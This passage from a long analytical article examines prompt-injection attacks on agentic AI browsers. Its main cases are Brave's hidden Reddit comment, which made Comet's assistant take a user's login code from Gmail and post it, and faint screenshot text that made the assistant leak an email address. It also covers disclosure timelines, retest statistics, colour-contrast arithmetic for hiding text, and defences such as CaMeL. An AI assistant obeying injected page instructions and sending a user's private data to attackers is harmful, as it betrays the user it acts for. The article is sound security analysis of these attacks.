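| Report text in hidden HTML elements | No | 3 |
| Enter text because the page said to | No | 2 |
| Run its own JavaScript on the page | No | 1 |
| Draw on chat history from other tabs | Yes | 4 |

Many pages contain embedded frames from other companies, especially advertisements. An advertisement on a webmail page normally can't read the mail around it, but an assistant that reads both and follows instructions in the advertisement can pass the mail to it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a simplified version of this theft against Atlas in Agent Mode, in both directions. They found the necessary conditions in Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome but no working injection, though they did not try hard to find one.

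In the test, Comet failed to read two open tabs from different sites at once. That limitation would not have stopped Brave's attack chain, because the assistant needed only one page at a time. It could visit each site in turn and remember what it had read.

The result on hidden text also doesn't show that Comet would have missed Brave's comment. The researchers hid their text in the page's HTML, whereas Brave's was behind a spoiler tag, which covers text that belongs to the visible discussion. More encouragingly, Comet did not follow a page's instruction to fill in a field, even though the researchers had asked it to take any actions the page specified, a more permissive request than asking for a summary. But the injection was deliberately naive, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a more sophisticated one might work.

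The chat history result shows that information can cross between websites without any injection. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet for all the animals Alice liked, and it listed seven gathered from past conversations and pages. An attacker could exploit this by planting false information. For example, if a user once asked about a fake bank page, the assistant might later give that page's phone number as the bank's.

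Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among those tested, supported the study with gifts. The results don't obviously favour Edge. It kept embedded frames away from its assistant, but its assistant was the only one that freely read open tabs from different sites.

Accounts of Perplexity's response differ. The paper says that OpenAI declined the report because the researchers had no end-to-end prompt injection attack, and that Perplexity had not replied. The university's news item says that both companies declined, without giving a reason. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's FAQ page attributes the objection to OpenAI and Firefox, but also lists Firefox among the companies that had not replied. One of the two mentions of Firefox looks like a slip for Perplexity. Only Origo, a Hungarian news site, directly attributes the objection to Perplexity, and it does not quote the company. Perplexity may well have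 made the objection, but the evidence is second-hand.

The objection would be accurate about the study, since the researchers did not complete an attack on Comet, but it would be a poor defence of the browser's design. Brave and Trail of Bits had already used prepared pages to get Comet's assistant into the user's mailbox in 2025, so the missing step had worked on earlier versions. The study did not show that it still worked in February 2026.

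### What Brave showed and what it said was possible

Brave demonstrated the theft of one email address and one login code. Chaikin and Sahib don't describe what an attacker would find in the stolen account, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests give some idea. Comet saves the user's conversations with the assistant to their Perplexity account, so an intruder could probably read them. A daily user's conversations could include summaries of private emails or work documents.

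Chaikin and Sahib say an attacker could also target banking sites, saved passwords, corporate systems and cloud storage, but their demonstration doesn't include any of these. Private email is the best supported of the wider claims, because the assistant had already opened the inbox to find the code, and Trail of Bits had stolen messages in the same way.

The attack could plausibly expose a bank balance too, since the assistant can open the bank's website as easily as Perplexity's account page if the user is signed in. Moving money would be harder because banks usually end idle sessions quickly, and many ask the customer to approve a payment on a separate device, which the assistant can't operate. A bank that sent its approval codes by email would be much more vulnerable.

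The claim about saved passwords has the least evidence. Brave published no test of it on Comet, and Comet's assistant left password fields alone in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests. The danger is real for some products, since ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome read even text that a password field displayed as dots.

Guardio's test with the fake Walmart page came closer to direct financial loss. Windows Central reports that Comet, told to buy an Apple Watch, added one to the cart there and used the saved card and billing details. The user had asked for a purchase, and the fake shop fooled Comet. The test shows that Comet could spend a user's money, but not that a hidden comment could have made it do so when the user had asked for a summary.

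## The report, the fix and the retests, July to August 2025

Brave found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity changed Comet, but Brave's first retest showed that the fix was incomplete. A second retest, on 13 August, suggested that the flaw was gone. Brave published the details on 20 August, then tested again and found that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

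The dates below come from the timeline at the end of Chaikin and Sahib's post, except the last, which they left undated.

| Date in 2025 | Days since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | 0 | Brave finds the vulnerability and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | 2 | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | 3 | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends Perplexity more details |
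| 11 August | 17 | Brave gives Perplexity a week's notice that it will publish |
| 13 August | 19 | Brave tests again and concludes that the vulnerability "appears to be patched" |
| 20 August | 26 | Brave publishes its post |
| 20 to 25 August | 26 to 31 | Brave adds an update saying that Perplexity has not fully mitigated this kind of attack and that it has reported the problem again |

The report arrived on a Friday, and by Sunday Perplexity had acknowledged it and made a change. Chaikin and Sahib list nothing between the first retest, on 28 July, and 11 August. They don't mention a second fix, though Perplexity presumably made one before the test of 13 August. Malwarebytes' *AI browsers could leave users penniless* (2025) reports two attempts at a fix. When Brave sent its notice on 11 August, the only retest in its timeline had found the flaw still open, so Brave either knew that another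 fix was coming or was prepared to publish without one.

### Dating the update

The update refers to testing done after the post appeared, so Brave can't have written it before 20 August. It was public by 25 August, when Willison linked to the post and noted that Brave had added an update reporting that the fixes had been defeated. Malwarebytes reported the same day that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated the attack, and a copy of The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* saved that day also describes the problem as unresolved. Brave therefore withdrew its favourable verdict within five days of publishing it.

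Several press accounts get the earlier dates wrong. SQ Magazine and Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity’s Comet that risked sensitive user data* both state that Brave first told Perplexity on 11 August, which was the date of the publication notice. Their version gives Perplexity nine days to respond instead of 26 and leaves out the first fix and its failure. PPC Land dates the first report to 20 August, which would mean Brave told Perplexity and the public on the same day.

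SQ Magazine and Digital Watch also say that the flaw was still unfixed when Brave published. That may well be true, but Brave did not believe it at the time. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* makes the opposite mistake. It gives the right date for the report, but it describes Brave's retest of 28 July as a more complete fix by Perplexity and says the problem is solved. Its author probably read the post before Brave added the update.

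### What Perplexity said

Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communications, said in a statement quoted by SQ Magazine, "This vulnerability is fixed." He added that Perplexity had a robust bounty program, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, and had worked directly with Brave to identify and repair this one. Perplexity also told reporters that it had patched the flaw before anyone noticed and that the flaw had exposed no user data.

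When Perplexity said nobody had noticed the flaw, it must have meant that no attacker had, since Brave obviously had. The company was in a good position to check for copies of Brave's demonstration, because each one would have made it send a login code after a request through the address with the trailing dot, which few people visit by accident. An attack that only read someone's email and sent it elsewhere would have been harder to find, although Perplexity's servers hosted the assistant's sessions and may have kept records of them. Perplexity has not explained how it reached its conclusion. But nobody appears to have reported a real theft carried out this way, and Comet had few users that summer.

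Dwyer may have made his statement before Brave published the update that it seems to contradict. SQ Magazine and Digital Watch both say Perplexity gave its confirmation to the technology site CNET after Brave's post, but neither gives the day. If Dwyer spoke before the update, he was repeating what Brave had concluded on 13 August.

The two companies may also have meant different things by "fixed". Dwyer was talking about a particular vulnerability. Chaikin and Sahib wrote in the update that Perplexity hadn't fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here", which covers more than the attack in their video. Both statements would be accurate if Perplexity had blocked the Reddit comment from the video every time but still let through a reworded comment, or one that sent the assistant to a different site.

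In most software, blocking one attack comes closer to blocking every attack of its kind. If a forum forgets to remove scripts from comments, its developers can correct the code that handles comments, and an attacker can't get around the fix by wording the script more persuasively. Such fixes sometimes miss a case, but developers can then find and fix that too. One participant in *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site*, a discussion of the flaw on the programmers' forum Hacker News, wrote that Chrome users know a Reddit comment can't be used to read their bank details, apart from bugs that engineers can definitively fix.

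A company that relies on the model to resist injected instructions can't offer the same assurance. It can make the model less likely to obey them, but somebody then has to decide how unlikely is good enough. In the same *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site* discussion, Sahib argued that a safeguard that catches 90% of the "easy" attacks is worth having, provided that it isn't the only one. He was defending Brave's own proposals, but his argument also applies to Perplexity's fix. A fix that stopped most attacks would have been an improvement, and Brave could still have correctly described it as incomplete. Neither company said what success rate it would accept.

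Perplexity's handling of another outside report that August suggests it defined a vulnerability rather narrowly. LayerX, a security company, told Perplexity on 27 and 28 August that a link with commands hidden in its address could make Comet's assistant collect data from the user's email or calendar, encode it and send it to an attacker. According to PPC Land, Perplexity allegedly replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the reports as not applicable. If LayerX's account is right, Perplexity was less receptive to outside reports a week after Brave's disclosure than Dwyer's statement praising its bounty program implied.

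### What Perplexity may have changed

Almost nothing is public about the fix. Chaikin and Sahib don't describe what Perplexity changed in July or what was different by 13 August, and PPC Land noted that the company published no roadmap showing which flaws it had addressed.

The narrowest fix would have been to redirect the dotted address to the ordinary one. This would have stopped the attack Brave filmed from working, but left the user's mailbox just as exposed.

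Perplexity could also have given the model firmer instructions to ignore commands in web pages, or filtered out suspicious text before the model received it. Either change would have stopped many versions of the comment, probably including Brave's original, but missed others. A much broader change would have prevented the assistant from opening any other website while it was writing a summary. The assistant then could not have reached Gmail, however convincing the comment's instructions were.

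Brave's later finding is some evidence against the broadest option. If the assistant had been unable to leave the page during a summary, further testing should not have found the same kind of attack, unless the restriction itself had a gap. A change to the model or a filter better fits the sequence of events, in which a first version failed within a day and a second passed a test but failed further testing. This is a guess from the outside, and Perplexity may have combined several changes.

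In an account of its safeguards published on 22 October 2025, Perplexity called malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry, PPC Land reports. That is consistent with Dwyer's statement only if he meant that Perplexity had fixed the particular attack Brave reported, rather than prompt injection in general.

Neither company seems to have announced that the second report was resolved. Brave's post still carried the update in June 2026, with no later note, and Sahib's summary, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, lists the disclosures and the press coverage but not how this one ended. The attack may no longer work, since Perplexity can change its servers without telling anyone and companies often don't update old blog posts.

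### Why a clean retest proves little

A test of an ordinary software bug usually gives the same result each time. If an input crashes a program before a repair but not afterwards, an engineer can be fairly confident after one try that the repair works for that input. But an AI assistant can respond differently to the same request, partly because language models normally generate text with some randomness.

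Comet's response varied between runs in Guardio's test with a fake Walmart page. In some runs it completed the purchase, in others it stopped at the checkout, and in others it refused outright over security concerns, according to Windows Central. A tester who tried only once and got a refusal could have reported that Comet was safe against fake shops.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a series of failed attacks can establish. Suppose that an injected comment works with probability *p* each time a user asks for a summary, and that the tries are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this chance is very small, a run of failures is good evidence that the true success rate is lower than *p*. The usual convention is to draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95%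 upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten tries, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so the bound is about 26%. An attack that fails ten times in a row could therefore still have a success rate of about one in four. The bound falls slowly as the tester adds tries.

| Tries, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
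| 300 | 1% |

After an attack fails ten times, its true success rate may well be zero, so the bound is not an estimate of that rate. Ten tries are too few to tell zero from a fairly high rate. About 35% of such tests (0.9^10) would miss an attack that works one time in ten.

A 3% success rate, which a hundred failures can't rule out, could still matter. An attacker who leaves a comment in a popular thread doesn't need it to work on any particular person. If a thousand Comet users, all signed in to the necessary accounts, asked for a summary of that thread, that rate would give the attacker about 30 of their Perplexity accounts.

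Chaikin and Sahib don't say how many times they ran the attack on 13 August, or whether they varied it. Their phrase "appears to be patched" was suitably cautious, although the same line of the timeline says testing "confirmed" it. A handful of tries would have been normal for a conventional bug, but even if they had all failed, the upper bound on the attack's success rate would have been about 45%.

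The arithmetic also applies only to the wording the tester used and the version of Comet running that day. A hundred failures with Brave's original comment would be very weak evidence about whether a different comment would work. The original is one of the least informative comments to retest, because Perplexity had it when it designed the fix. A more useful retest would have included new comments written to get around the fix, each tried many times.

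Attackers can run such tests themselves and post only the comment that works best, so the average success rate across wordings matters much less than the rate for the best wording they can find. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that probability misleads when an adversary chooses the input, so designers should assume the worst case. Another replied that all security is statistical, since compilers and processors have faults too. That is true, but an attacker usually can't exploit a processor fault by rewording English text until an attack works.

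A single successful attack proves that a fix is incomplete, however many attempts failed before it. Brave's retest of 28 July and its later update are therefore stronger evidence than the failed attacks of 13 August, as long as Brave reported them accurately. The three results also don't contradict each other. Perplexity's second fix may have made attacks succeed much less often, so that all of Brave's attempts failed on 13 August and it needed more tries, or better wordings, to succeed again. Perplexity may also have changed something on its servers between the tests.

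### Whether 26 days was fair

Security researchers usually report a flaw to a company privately and give it a fixed time to respond before they publish. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for vulnerability reports, allows 45, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them on to vendors, allows 120. Brave waited 26 days, little more than half the shortest of these periods.

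These periods are limits for companies that haven't produced a fix, though, and researchers often publish sooner once one exists. Brave published a week after it concluded that Perplexity's fix worked. Project Zero would normally have waited 30 days from then to give users time to install the update. Waiting matters less for a product like Comet, which runs partly on Perplexity's servers, where the company can change the assistant's behaviour for everyone at once. But users may still have needed to install an update, because the rest of Comet runs on their computers and nobody outside the two companies knows which part Perplexity changed.

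The stronger criticism is that Brave set a publication date too early. It gave notice on 11 August, 17 days after its first report, when its timeline shows no successful fix and there was no known attack under way that might have justified the hurry. If the test two days later had failed, Brave would have had to postpone publication or describe an attack that still worked. Comet was still restricted mainly to paying customers, which limited the possible harm, but those customers had given an assistant access to their email.

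When Brave published the steps of its demonstration, it did not know that Comet was still vulnerable to a similar attack. Anyone could read those steps while the vulnerability remained, for at least part of late August. Brave could have avoided this by testing more thoroughly before 20 August. The additional danger was probably modest, because researchers had described indirect prompt injection publicly since 2023 and the post only outlined the attack. An attacker would still have had to find wording that got past the fix.

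A longer deadline might not have helped much. Ninety days is a reasonable time to fix faulty code, but the general weakness behind this attack had survived the fixes Perplexity made after its pre-launch audit by Trail of Bits, and Perplexity still described the problem as unsolved on 22 October, 89 days after Brave's report. If Brave had waited until this kind of attack was impossible, it might never have published, and Comet's users would not have known about the risk. A deadline can still give a company time to block the known version of an attack and warn its customers.

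### Brave's interest and its evidence

Brave was building a rival agent and stood to gain if people distrusted Comet, but it doesn't seem to have tried to do as much damage as possible. It could have published on 28 July, when its attack worked and Perplexity's fix had failed, but it sent Perplexity more details and waited. Its timeline records that Perplexity responded within two days. Brave also published its 13 August conclusion, which favoured Perplexity, and later had to correct it publicly.

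Some of Brave's claims are better supported than others. For the original attack, Brave published a video and steps to reproduce it, and Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability. Brave is a competitor, but that acknowledgment removes most of the doubt about its motives, since Perplexity had every reason to dispute a false report. The claim that the first fix failed rests on Brave's word alone, though Perplexity's apparent second attempt supports it. The update has the least evidence. Brave gave no video, wording, success rate or date, and Perplexity does not seem to have confirmed it, so readers have to take the details on trust. It is still believable, because the fix had failed before and attacks of this kind are hard to rule out.

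Tom's Hardware pointed out that Brave and Guardio found their flaws independently, and that both gained more by disclosing them than they would have by exploiting them. Commercial rivalry can be useful, since few people outside the industry had the time, the skill and a reason to test a browser that had been on sale for just over two weeks.

Brave's interest may have distorted its post in a less obvious way, since a company developing an agentic browser benefits if readers conclude that Comet was badly built, but loses if they conclude that nobody should build agentic browsers. Willison accepted the finding without hesitation but thought Brave was open to the same criticism. He strongly expected that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build one safely. Some Hacker News commenters went further and attributed Brave's belief in workable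 defences to its financial stake. Sahib replied there that the measures in the post were "necessary, not sufficient", a more modest claim than the post's statement that they could have prevented attacks of this nature.

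## Instructions hidden in screenshots: the October 2025 follow-up

Chaikin kept testing Comet after the August disclosure, and on 1 October 2025 he reported a second way to take control of its assistant. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it, and Brave showed that the assistant would follow barely visible instructions in the screenshot.

The attacker writes instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background in an image, then puts the image on a web page. When a user takes a screenshot that includes the image and asks a question about it, Comet extracts the text and passes it to the language model along with the question. The model then follows the instructions and operates the browser, much as it did after reading the Reddit comment.

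Willison's notes on Brave's post describe the recorded demonstration. The picture shows a yellow wall with weathered wooden shutters, and the words below it look like the title of an artwork. When the user asks who the author is, the assistant reports that it is reading an attached file and searching for the author. Following the hidden instructions, it also opens the user's Perplexity account page, finds their email address, and opens a page on another website with that email address in the URL. Some of the instructions seem to have appeared in the assistant's panel as it worked, so an attentive user might have noticed the attack.

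### An email address inside a web address

A web address can carry data after a question mark. Search engines use this to pass along the words of a search, but the data can be anything, as in `example.com/?anna@example.org`. A browser that opens this address sends all of it to the server at `example.com`. Servers commonly log the addresses that browsers request, so the attacker only has to read the log. The page doesn't need to exist, because the server receives the address either way.

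The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the assistant opens the address as a user would. Encryption doesn't help either, because the request goes to the attacker's server, which can decrypt it.

The table compares the two demonstrations. The sign-in requirements are partly inferences from the steps that Brave describes.

| | August: Reddit comment | October: screenshot |
|---|---|---|
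| Where the instructions were | In a comment, behind a spoiler tag | In an image, as faint letters |
| What the user did | Clicked a button to summarise the page | Took a screenshot and asked about it |
| Where the user had to be signed in | Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit | Perplexity |
| How the data left the browser | In a public reply on Reddit | In a web address that the assistant opened |
| Who could read the data | Anyone who saw the thread | Whoever ran the receiving website |
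| What Brave showed to be lost | An email address and a login code, enough to take over the Perplexity account | An email address |

The October attack had fewer steps that could fail, but it also stole much less. An email address doesn't let anyone into an account, and most people give theirs out freely. The loss still matters somewhat, because websites normally can't identify their visitors. An attacker who learns that a particular person uses Comet and has just looked at a particular page can send them a convincing fraudulent email.

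Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* opens by saying that the flaws could let malicious sites into users' bank and email accounts. Brave didn't show Comet's assistant opening a mailbox or a bank's website after reading a screenshot. The fear is still reasonable, because an assistant that can copy an email address into a web address can copy other text too, and servers commonly accept web addresses several thousand characters long.

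The attack probably also had a smaller reach. Summarising a page is one of the main uses of Comet's assistant, whereas the screenshot attack needs someone to capture the part of a page that contains the hidden text. Brave doesn't say how often the attack succeeded or whether the user had to ask a question as well as take a screenshot. Nolan (2025) writes in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that the commands run when a user takes a screenshot, but in the recording the user also typed a question.

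Both demonstrations began by opening the same Perplexity account page. Seven weeks after Brave's attack had failed in a retest, an injected instruction could still send the assistant to that page while it was supposed to be answering a question about a picture. So either Perplexity had no general rule against opening pages unrelated to the user's request, or the rule didn't cover screenshots. The summer's fix may have blocked later parts of the August attack, such as requesting the login code, but Brave doesn't say whether it tried them again.

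### Why a filter on page text misses the instructions

If Perplexity had responded to the August attack by checking the text of each page for suspicious instructions before the model received it, the check would have found nothing on the page with the yellow wall. A page's source code usually identifies a picture only by its file name, perhaps with a short description for blind readers. The attacker's words exist only as coloured pixels in the image file. A more careful filter that looked for text nearly matching its background colour would also miss them, because it would get text colours from the page's styling, which doesn't include the colours of letters drawn into a picture.

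Brave says that screenshots get past "traditional text-based input sanitization", the usual practice of cleaning text before a program uses it. Brave doesn't know what filters Comet had in October, so the demonstration can't show that the attack defeated a particular one.

The fix depends on how Comet reads screenshots, which Brave could only guess. Brave suspected optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program recognizes the shapes of letters and outputs ordinary text. Perplexity could pass that text through the same filter as the text of a page. But many recent language models accept images directly. They convert small patches of the picture into numbers and process them alongside the words of the prompt, without first producing a transcript that a filter could check. The assistant's remark about an attached file is consistent with either method.

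If the model reads the picture directly, Perplexity could still run OCR separately and check the extracted text. But the model and the OCR program may not read the same words. An attacker could look for colours or lettering that the model can read but the OCR program can't, and the model would then follow instructions that the filter missed. Researchers have since tested detectors that examine the screenshot itself.

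### Why people miss text that software can read

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, defines a formula for how easily people can distinguish text from its background. The formula helps designers keep text readable for people with poor eyesight, but it can also show how an attacker makes text hard to read.

A screen makes each colour from red, green and blue light, and software normally stores the amount of each as a number from 0 to 255. W3C's *Technique G18* first divides each number by 255. It then converts the result, *c*, to a value proportional to the actual amount of light:

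((*c* + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

(For very dark values, where *c* is at most 0.04045, the formula is *c* / 12.92 instead.) The three converted values *R*, *G* and *B* give the colour's relative luminance, which is roughly how bright it looks on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

*L* = 0.2126*R* + 0.7152*G* + 0.0722*B*

The contrast ratio compares the lighter colour, with luminance *L*₁, to the darker one, with luminance *L*₂:

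(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

The contrast ratio runs from 1 to 1, for two colours of equal luminance, to 21 to 1, for black on white. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* sets a minimum of 4.5 to 1 for text of ordinary size. It gets this figure by taking the 3 to 1 that older standards recommend for people with normal vision and multiplying it by 1.5, to allow for the loss of contrast sensitivity from moderately poor eyesight, typical of people around 80.

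Brave describes its colours only in words, so the calculation below uses standard web colours as an illustration. W3C defines "lightblue" as 173 red, 216 green and 230 blue, and its *CSS3/Color/Basic color keywords* defines "yellow" as full red and green with no blue. The table's third row uses a much fainter colour, one part lightblue mixed with nine parts yellow.

| Text colour | Red, green, blue | Relative luminance | Contrast with yellow |
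|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 19.6 to 1 |
| Lightblue | 173, 216, 230 | 0.637 | 1.42 to 1 |
| One-tenth lightblue | 247, 251, 23 | 0.888 | 1.04 to 1 |

Yellow has a luminance of 0.928, so the ratio for lightblue on yellow is 0.978 divided by 0.687, or about 1.4 to 1. This is less than a third of W3C's minimum and less than half of the older standard for normal vision. WebAIM, an organisation that promotes accessible websites, gives the same ratio for pure green text on a white page.

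The ratio is low because light blue and yellow differ mainly in the amount of blue, which adds very little to how bright a colour looks and so counts for only 7% in the formula. Reading small letters depends mainly on differences in brightness, so lightblue text on yellow would be hard to read, though someone with normal colour vision would still notice it. Brave calls its text nearly invisible, so its colours were presumably closer together than these two, perhaps more like the faint mixture in the last row. The texture of a weathered wall would also help to hide thin letters.

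A computer works with the stored numbers, and the blue value is 23 in the faint mixture but 0 in the surrounding yellow. Few people would see this difference, but a program could recover the letters perfectly by marking every dot with a blue value above 10. The result would be less tidy with a real photograph, where colours vary from dot to dot. If a program first converted the picture to shades of grey, the two colours would become almost the same. An attacker would have to experiment to find a combination that Comet could read and a person couldn't, and Brave evidently found one.

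### The timeline and Perplexity's response

Brave reported the screenshot attack to Perplexity on 1 October, gave notice the next day that it would publish, and published on 21 October. Its timeline lists no acknowledgement, fix or retest. For the attack it reported in the summer, Brave had waited 17 days before giving notice, and published only after a test in which the attack appeared to fail.

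Brave's decision to publish in October is harder to defend than its decision in August. Perplexity had 20 days before publication instead of 26, and Brave reported no evidence of a fix. Comet had also become free for everyone on 2 October, so many more people could have been exposed. However, Brave delayed disclosing a flaw in another browser at that vendor's request, and it mentions no such request from Perplexity.

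The post appeared on the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a new competitor, but Brave had chosen the date at least a week earlier. Opera, which makes the other browser, says that Brave's report of 14 October already gave 21 October as the planned publication date.

Perplexity does not seem to have replied publicly to the screenshot finding. Neither Nolan's article in Fortune nor Search Engine Journal's report includes a response from the company, and the claim of a fix that PPC Land quotes concerns the August flaw. The closest thing to a reply is *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet*, a general account of the browser's safeguards that Perplexity published a day after Brave's post. The passage PPC Land quotes from it doesn't mention screenshots.

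PPC Land also writes that Brave went public after Perplexity "allegedly dismissed earlier reports". The only dismissal the article describes is of LayerX's reports in August, though readers could think the phrase refers to the screenshot report.

Willison noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw. Brave's timeline has no entry for a fix, which is weak evidence that Perplexity had not fixed the flaw by 21 October, because Brave records fixes in its other timelines when it knows of them.

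### Fellou and the claim of a systemic problem

The same post describes a flaw in Fellou, another agentic browser, that required even less from the user. Fellou partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. When a user asked its assistant to open a web page, Fellou sent the page's text to its language model, even though the user had asked nothing about the page. In the demonstration, the assistant then went to Gmail. The page's instructions were to read the subject line of a recent email and send it out in a web address. This could expose login codes, which some services put in the subject line.

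The page contained instructions for the assistant to follow when someone asked for a summary. The assistant followed them even though the user had only asked it to open the page. Search Engine Journal says the attack needed no explicit interaction with the assistant, which is slightly wrong, because the user did ask the assistant to go there. Brave didn't show that typing the address by hand would have had the same effect. Brave reported the flaw to Fellou on 20 August, and its timeline lists no fix for this one either.

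Fellou's behaviour shows the limits of a defence that looks for concealment, since these instructions were in plain view.

The flaw Brave had withheld was in Opera Neon. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that text hidden in a page's HTML made the assistant leak the user's email address from their Opera account page. Opera could reproduce the attack in only 10% of its attempts, and fixed the flaw on the day its staff noticed the report.

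Brave concluded that indirect prompt injection is "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". It attributes the problem to these products mixing the user's request with untrusted content in the same prompt, then letting the model take powerful actions in the user's name. This fits the cases well, since the instructions arrived through a comment, a picture, visible text and hidden HTML, and each time the assistant used the user's logged-in sessions to fetch something private.

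However, three browsers are a small sample, and Brave published only successful attacks. It doesn't list the products it tested or say whether any of them resisted. Sahib's later summary, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says the follow-up disclosures "proved" that the whole industry was at severe risk, but attacks on three products can't prove that. The risk also evidently varied, since Fellou resisted some hidden instructions and Opera Neon usually failed to carry out the attack.

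Better support for the claim comes from outside Brave. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem," according to Nolan. In December, OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI was selling an agentic browser and had good reason to reassure its customers, so its admission is stronger evidence than a rival's warning. The admission was also convenient, because a company can more easily excuse a flaw in its own product if every competitor has the same problem.

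The security researcher Bruce Schneier goes further in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025). He argues that current language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, that the number of possible attacks is infinite, and that nobody can block them as a class without new fundamental science. His first claim is too absolute, since models often do ignore instructions in a web page, but the number of possible attacks is a good reason not to rely on that resistance to protect someone's mailbox.

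The damage from a successful injection can vary. Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, told Nolan that an assistant needs access to the user's data and privileges to be useful, and that tricking an assistant with that access is like tricking the user. Answering a question about the yellow wall, though, did not require opening the user's account page.

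## Browser designs that would have stopped the attack

In their August post, Chaikin and Sahib propose four changes to agentic browsers that they say could have prevented attacks like theirs. The browser should separate the user's instructions from the page, check the assistant's actions against the user's request, ask the user before sensitive actions, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Each would have stopped the Reddit attack if it had worked perfectly, but some depend much more than others on a model making the right decision.

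### Separating the request from the page

Under this proposal, the browser sends the user's request and the page's text to its servers separately and treats the page as untrusted. If the model always kept the two separate, it would treat the Reddit comment as part of the discussion to summarise, and the attack would fail before the assistant opened anything. The October attack would also fail if the browser treated text from screenshots as untrusted. According to Brave, Comet did not.

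Willison responded, "If only it were that easy!" He argued that nobody had yet demonstrated a convincing way to make a model distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, despite nearly three years of attempts. The security company Zenity Labs later forged the marker that Comet uses for its own reminders. Its *PerplexedBrowser* (2026) describes how the company extracted the hidden instructions that Perplexity gives Comet's assistant, found the marker, and put it in a calendar invitation to give the text below it more authority.

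Brave's post says that once the model has received both the user's request and the page, the browser must treat the model's output as potentially unsafe. The post's wording also seems to have changed. Willison quotes Brave as asking browsers to separate the request from the page when sending them "to the model", but the post now says "to the backend". A browser can easily keep them in separate fields until they reach a server. That wouldn't have stopped the attack, but it preserves a reliable record of the user's request, which any later check on the assistant needs.

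Sahib replied on Hacker News that Brave was aware of CaMeL, a design that Willison calls his favourite credible approach to the problem. That reply is a weak answer to the objection, but the CaMeL paper offers a better one. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models and never shows untrusted text to the one that decides what to do, instead of training a model to keep instructions and data apart.

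The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. For a summary, the program might read the current page, pass the text to the other model to summarise, and display the result. The model that reads the page cannot open websites, send messages or change the program. Brave's comment could still have spoiled the summary, but the program would have had no step that opened Gmail.

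Even when the program is fixed, an attacker can change the data that passes through it. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob at the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address, and the program will run as planned but send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and ordinary code checks this record before the program sends anything.

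CaMeL's main limit in a browser is that it must plan its actions before it reads the page. An assistant booking a hotel can't know which buttons it will need until it has seen the site, and it may have to change the plan if the dates are full. Someone also has to write the rules on which data may go where, and if the rules are too strict, the browser will constantly ask the user for permission. CaMeL also doesn't stop a page from corrupting the assistant's answer, so a dishonest applicant who tells an AI system to rank them first could still succeed.

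### Checking each action against the request

Chaikin and Sahib want an independent check that compares each action the model proposes with the user's request before the browser acts. Brave and Google have since built this check as a second model, which Brave calls an alignment checker.

The August attack should have been easy to catch by checking the assistant's actions against the user's request. The user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, and the assistant's first action was to open an account page on another website. That action had nothing to do with the request, so the check wouldn't have required finding the hidden comment. In the October attack, the user asked who had made a picture, which could justify a web search but not opening the user's Perplexity account.

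The check is harder when a request could reasonably lead to many sites. In Zenity Labs' attack on Comet, the user asked the browser to accept a meeting invitation, which claimed that the normal "Yes" button was broken and that accepting required visiting another site. Real invitations often link to other sites. Zenity Labs calls the technique "intent collision" because the attacker presents each step as part of the user's task. A checker that accepts this framing will approve the steps.

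An attack with many steps gives the checker more chances to catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker misses one unwanted action in five. The August attack needed at least four actions (opening the account page, requesting the code, opening Gmail and posting the reply), so the chance of missing all four would be 0.2^4, or about 1 in 600. The October attack needed only two, so the chance would be 1 in 25. These figures overstate the protection because they assume that the misses are independent, whereas an argument that fools a checker once will probably fool it again.

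A checker can also stop harmless actions. If it wrongly stops 1% of them and a typical task takes 20 actions, it will interrupt about 18% of ordinary tasks (1 − 0.99^20). Each check also takes time and costs money, since a second model has to run before the browser can act.

### Asking the user first

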